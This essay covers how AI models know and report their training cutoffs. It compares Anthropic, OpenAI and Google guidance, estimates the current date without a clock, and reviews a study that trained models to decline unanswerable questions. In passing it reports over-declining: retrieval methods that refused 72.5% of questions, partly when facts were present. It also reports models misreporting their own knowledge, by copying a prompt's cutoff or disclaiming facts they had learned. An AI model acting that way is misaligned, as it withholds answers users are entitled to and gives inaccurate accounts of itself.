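The published prompts are only some of the instructions Claude receives. Anthropic's *System prompts* says they apply to some chats with web search turned off, while chats with search on use unpublished versions. They don't apply to the API, the service through which developers build Claude into their own products. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from its published prompt, and the model described further blocks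 of instructions for search, memory and other tools. The prompts also show what Anthropic wants the model to do but not how often it complies.

### Two cutoffs for one model

Anthropic distinguishes a model's reliable knowledge cutoff from its training data cutoff. *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's documentation page for that model, defines the reliable knowledge cutoff as the date up to which knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Both dates are June 2026 for Fable 5.1, but they differ by five months for the older Claude Haiku 4.5. The Fable page gives Haiku's reliable cutoff as February 2025, and *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, an Anthropic help page for users, puts the end of its training data in July 2025.

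| Model | Reliable cutoff | Training data end | First prompt or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | July 2025 | 15 October 2025 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Early August 2025 | August 2025 | 17 February 2026 |
| Opus 4.7 | End of January 2026 | January 2026 | 16 April 2026 |
| Opus 5 | End of May 2026 | Before 9 June 2026 | 24 July 2026 |
| Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 |

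The training date for Opus 5 is inferred from the notice about Fable 5, which describes Fable 5's release on 9 June as later than the training data. The date of Opus 5's first prompt comes from Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026).

The distinction is sensible because when a corpus ends, little has been written yet about its final months. But Anthropic's definition doesn't specify how far accuracy must fall before knowledge counts as unreliable, so outsiders can't easily compare the date with a measured cutoff.

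The distinction has also become harder to find. The October 2026 table in Anthropic's *Models overview* has a single row of dates, which lists June 2026 for all four models, and Anthropic kept that format when it added Fable 5.2. The page refers readers to the company's Transparency Hub for the two separate cutoffs, but the summaries there for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 contain neither date (Anthropic, 2026).

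### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns users that the models learn from data up to a certain point and that answers don't include information about later events unless the model uses tools. This is slightly too strong, because a model can learn a good deal about a later event, such as the date and place of the next Olympics, from text written about the plans before its cutoff.

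The same page warns that a model may sound confident when it is wrong, and explains that search is available by default. As the Maduro answers showed, a model doesn't always use search when it is available, so the more practical part is OpenAI's advice to check whether a reply cites web sources.

OpenAI sets out the rules for its models in the Model Spec, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The *Model Spec* (2025) lists avoiding errors and expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from errors.

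Developers who use an API may not want the company to supply a date. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users complain that the company adds a date and default instructions to their prompts. The thread is not a statement by OpenAI, but the complaint makes sense, because a researcher running a backtest set in 2023 would have two conflicting dates in the same prompt.

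When tanaikech (2025) asked Gemini for the date through Google's API, the model replied that it had no clock and could give only its cutoff (*Importance of time information in Gemini and current time handling*). Once the developer put the date in the system instruction, Gemini used it correctly. In a thread on Google's forum, *Does the Gemini API natively know the current date*, one user reports that Gemini models gave the wrong weekday for many dates. Another found that in a project full of words like "yesterday" and "today", the model made mistakes even with the date in its instructions. These are anecdotes, but they fit the finding by van Adrichem and colleagues that a year in the prompt often fails to change a model's verb tenses.

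### Repeating a date and reporting on knowledge

If a user of the Claude app asks Opus 5 for its cutoff, the model can answer accurately by copying "the end of May 2026" from its prompt. A model that had learned nothing since 2020 could give the same answer from the same prompt, so the answer isn't evidence about what Opus 5 knows.

A model reporting on its own knowledge would have to draw on what it learned in training rather than copy a date from its prompt. One way to test this is to change the date in the prompt. If the model's stated cutoff changes with it, the model was copying. If the model starts to deny knowing facts from early 2026 that it gave correctly the day before, the prompt is overriding its memory. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5 mentions that users can switch models mid-conversation, so a different cutoff in an earlier message may have been right for the model that wrote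 it. A model that copied that date would be giving another model's cutoff as its own.

Even an accurate cutoff describes the training corpus as a whole, not any one fact in it. Suppose a country held an election in March 2026, and thousands of pages name the winner but only one gives the vote count in a small district. Both facts come from before Opus 5's cutoff, but the model is far more likely to have learned the winner. A user who knows only the cutoff has no reason to trust one answer more than the other.

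Haiku 4.5 has two published dates, February 2025 and July 2025, which would lead to different expectations about an event in April 2025. Someone who has read only the earlier date will expect the model to have no information about the event, while someone who has read only the later one will expect it to have some. The model may or may not have learned of the event, and the user has to ask about it to find out. The reply can still mislead, since GPT-5 disclaimed knowledge of many financial facts that it could pick from a list.

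### Estimating today's date without a clock

A model that receives no date can still do better than giving the end of its training data, which is always too early. It can add the usual delay before release and then the time that a model stays in use:

today ≈ end of data + delay before release + time since release

Fable 5.1's training data, for example, end in June 2026. They can't contain its own release date, but they may well cover the releases of Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which came out about 7.5, 6.5 and 2.5 months after their reliable cutoffs. These delays averaged 5.5 months and had been getting shorter, so 5 months is a reasonable guess for Fable 5.1.

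For the time in use, Anthropic promises not to retire Fable 5.1 before 1 September 2027, a year after its release. People don't spread their questions evenly over that year, because many move to the next model. Fable 5.2 was already on Anthropic's list by 9 November. Suppose that half of the questions arrive in the first two months and the other half are spread evenly over the next ten. The average question then comes four months after release:

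0.5 × 1 month + 0.5 × 7 months = 4 months

| | Earliest | Best guess | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of data | End of June 2026 | End of June 2026 | End of June 2026 |
| Delay before release | 2 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| Time since release | None | 4 months | 12 months |
| Estimated date | End of August 2026 | End of March 2027 | End of February 2028 |

So a good answer would be "probably early 2027, but it could be any time from late summer 2026 to early 2028". The real delay was only two months, and someone who knew that would subtract three months from the best guess and get the end of December 2026.

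The latest date is not a hard limit. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's help page still listed Claude Opus 3, whose training data end in August 2023. The delays also vary between companies. Gemini 3 came out about ten months after its stated cutoff, longer than any delay used here.

A model's estimate of the current date depends most on the training cutoff it starts from. A developer can give the model its cutoff in post-training or in the prompt. A model that has to guess its cutoff will often place it too early. GPT-OSS-120B, which gave its cutoff as September 2021, would have started nearly three years too early. Any date from the user or the prompt is better evidence than this calculation, unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. If Gemini 3 had made the same calculation when Karpathy told it the date, the result would have made November 2025 entirely plausible.

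### Two reasons for not knowing

A model can lack an answer for two reasons, and they call for different replies. If a user asks about a typhoon that supposedly devastated Tokyo in 2019, and the model has learned of no such storm, it should say it has no record of one. If the user gives the typhoon a date after the model's data ends, the model should say the event would be later than its data. As with the Maduro question, a missing record is evidence against an event only if the data would have covered it. An assistant that answers "I don't know" in both cases leaves out useful evidence that the 2019 storm didn't happen.

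An invented world is good for teaching this difference because the researchers decide which events leave a record. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 41 sets of events dated 2030 to 2035, including typhoons, a British general election and a football World Cup. Annotators checked that the events were consistent, so that no two disasters struck the same place at the same time, and edited about 35% of the entries by hand.

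The main experiment taught three small assistants 542 facts from 29 of these events, using 210 news articles written by GPT-4.1. The models trained on the articles by next-token prediction, then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When a question about the events could be answered from the data, the preferred answer reasoned its way to the right fact, and the rejected one was outdated, invented or an unnecessary "I don't know". In about 40% of the event pairs, the data held no answer, so the preferred response declined and the rejected one made something up.

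For each pair, this part of the training minimises

loss = −log σ(*β* × [log(P(preferred) / P₀(preferred)) − log(P(rejected) / P₀(rejected))])

where P₀ is the probability that the model gave to an answer before this stage, *β* is a constant (here 0.1) and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

The models then trained on general preference data from Tülu 3 so that they would keep their other abilities. The table compares their accuracy on the events with the average of the two best methods that put the facts in the prompt. The last three columns give the share of 258 unanswerable questions that each model correctly declined.

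| Model | Accuracy, facts in prompt | Accuracy, full training | Declined, original | Declined, event data only | Declined, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 73.7% | 81.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 57.7% | 64.9% | 77.1% | 62.8% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53.7% | 79.1% | 66.7% | 72.5% | 74.8% |

All three models learned the events better than they could use them from a prompt. The results for declining to answer are mixed. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the general data largely preserved this ability, but OLMo 3 fell 11 points below its starting level. Llama improved by six questions.

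The study doesn't show that a model can distinguish between events missing from its data and events that happened after its data ends. The unanswerable questions in training were about either names new to the model or details too fine for any article, such as the exact temperature during a hurricane. Neither category depends on dates. The test includes both unrecorded events from 2030 to 2035 and events after 2035, but it gives one score for everything and counts a plain refusal as correct in every case. To teach the difference, researchers could end the invented world's data in 2033, include forecasts of some events in 2034, and reward "no record" and "later than my data" separately.

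The finished models also show how little a cutoff date can indicate about what the training data covers. The latest events in their data are dated 2035, so 2035 would be an accurate cutoff. But the real text they trained on ends years before 2030, and their data contains almost nothing about 2028 except what people had planned for it.

Models can also decline too often. When models used several older methods that search for relevant facts and put them in the prompt, they declined to answer 72.5% of the questions and answered only 17.1% correctly. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a habit of declining even when the facts were there, but they also report that the searches often failed to find the right facts, in which case declining was reasonable.

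### What an honest self-report contains

An honest answer about an event would include what the model recalls, whether that comes from a report or only from forecast text, how sure it is, and what may have changed since. Suppose that an assistant with data to the end of May 2026 gets two questions in November with search turned off:

| | Who won the 2026 World Cup? | Who is the mayor of this town? |
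|---|---|---|
| What it recalls | A final planned for 19 July 2026 | The winner of the last election it learned about |
| Kind of text | Forecast text only | A few reports |
| How sure it is | Very sure of the plan, no knowledge of the winner | Fairly sure of the name |
| What may have changed | The final has probably taken place | The mayor may have left office |

In a conversation, the model could answer the first question in one sentence, explaining that its data end before the tournament, that the final should have taken place in July, and that it doesn't know the result. It could add which teams the bookmakers favoured, as long as it labelled this as a forecast.

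The kind of text a claim came from is the hardest part for a model to report honestly, because it may not have kept any trace of whether the source was a preview or a report. Slocum and colleagues' models absorbed claims even from documents that began with a notice that they were false, which adds to the concern. A model that can't tell could compare the date of the event with its cutoff. If the event comes later, the memory must come from forecast text or fiction, unless the information was in the prompt or the real cutoff is later than the stated one.

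A model's stated confidence is useful only if it matches the results, so about 80% of the answers it calls 80% certain should be right. Tests that count only right answers don't check this. Anthropic's Transparency Hub describes a better kind of test, which marks each response as right, wrong or declined without letting the model look anything up. On this test, Sonnet 5.5 got more questions right than Sonnet 5 but also gave slightly more wrong answers. The test shows whether a model declines when it should, but not whether it gives the right reason for declining.

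### When to leave the caveats out

Someone who asks for the capital of France doesn't need a paragraph on training data. If every answer ends with the same warning about the cutoff, users stop reading it and can't tell which answers need checking. Anthropic's prompts ask models to keep caveats brief and not to mention the cutoff where it isn't relevant.

Whether a caveat is worth including depends on how likely the answer is to have changed and how much harm an outdated answer would do. If changes are equally likely at any time,

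P(changed) = 1 − exp(−gap / average time between changes)

For Fable 5.1, the best guess for the gap between its data and the present was nine months. If football managers last a year and a half on average and heads of government six years, the model's answer about who holds the job has a 39% chance of being out of date for a manager and 12% for a head of government. With a gap of twenty months, the longest in the estimate, these chances rise to 67% and 24%. Changes often follow a calendar, so if the training data shows that an election was due during the gap, the model should use that instead of the average.

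A model can leave out the caveat when the answer can't have changed, as with the boiling point of water or the winner of the 1966 World Cup. It can also leave it out when it has just found a current source, since the date of the source is more useful than the date of the training data. Within one conversation, a single warning usually covers similar questions that follow. The user doesn't need one in a short story or a quiz about the past.

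When someone is about to act on the answer, the model should search or tell the user where to check. The address of a polling station, a visa rule or a tax deadline may be unlikely to have changed, but a mistake could keep the user from voting or lead to a fine. For most other questions about the present, it is enough to include a date in the sentence. "As of May 2026, the manager was Smith" is only four words longer than the same answer without the date.
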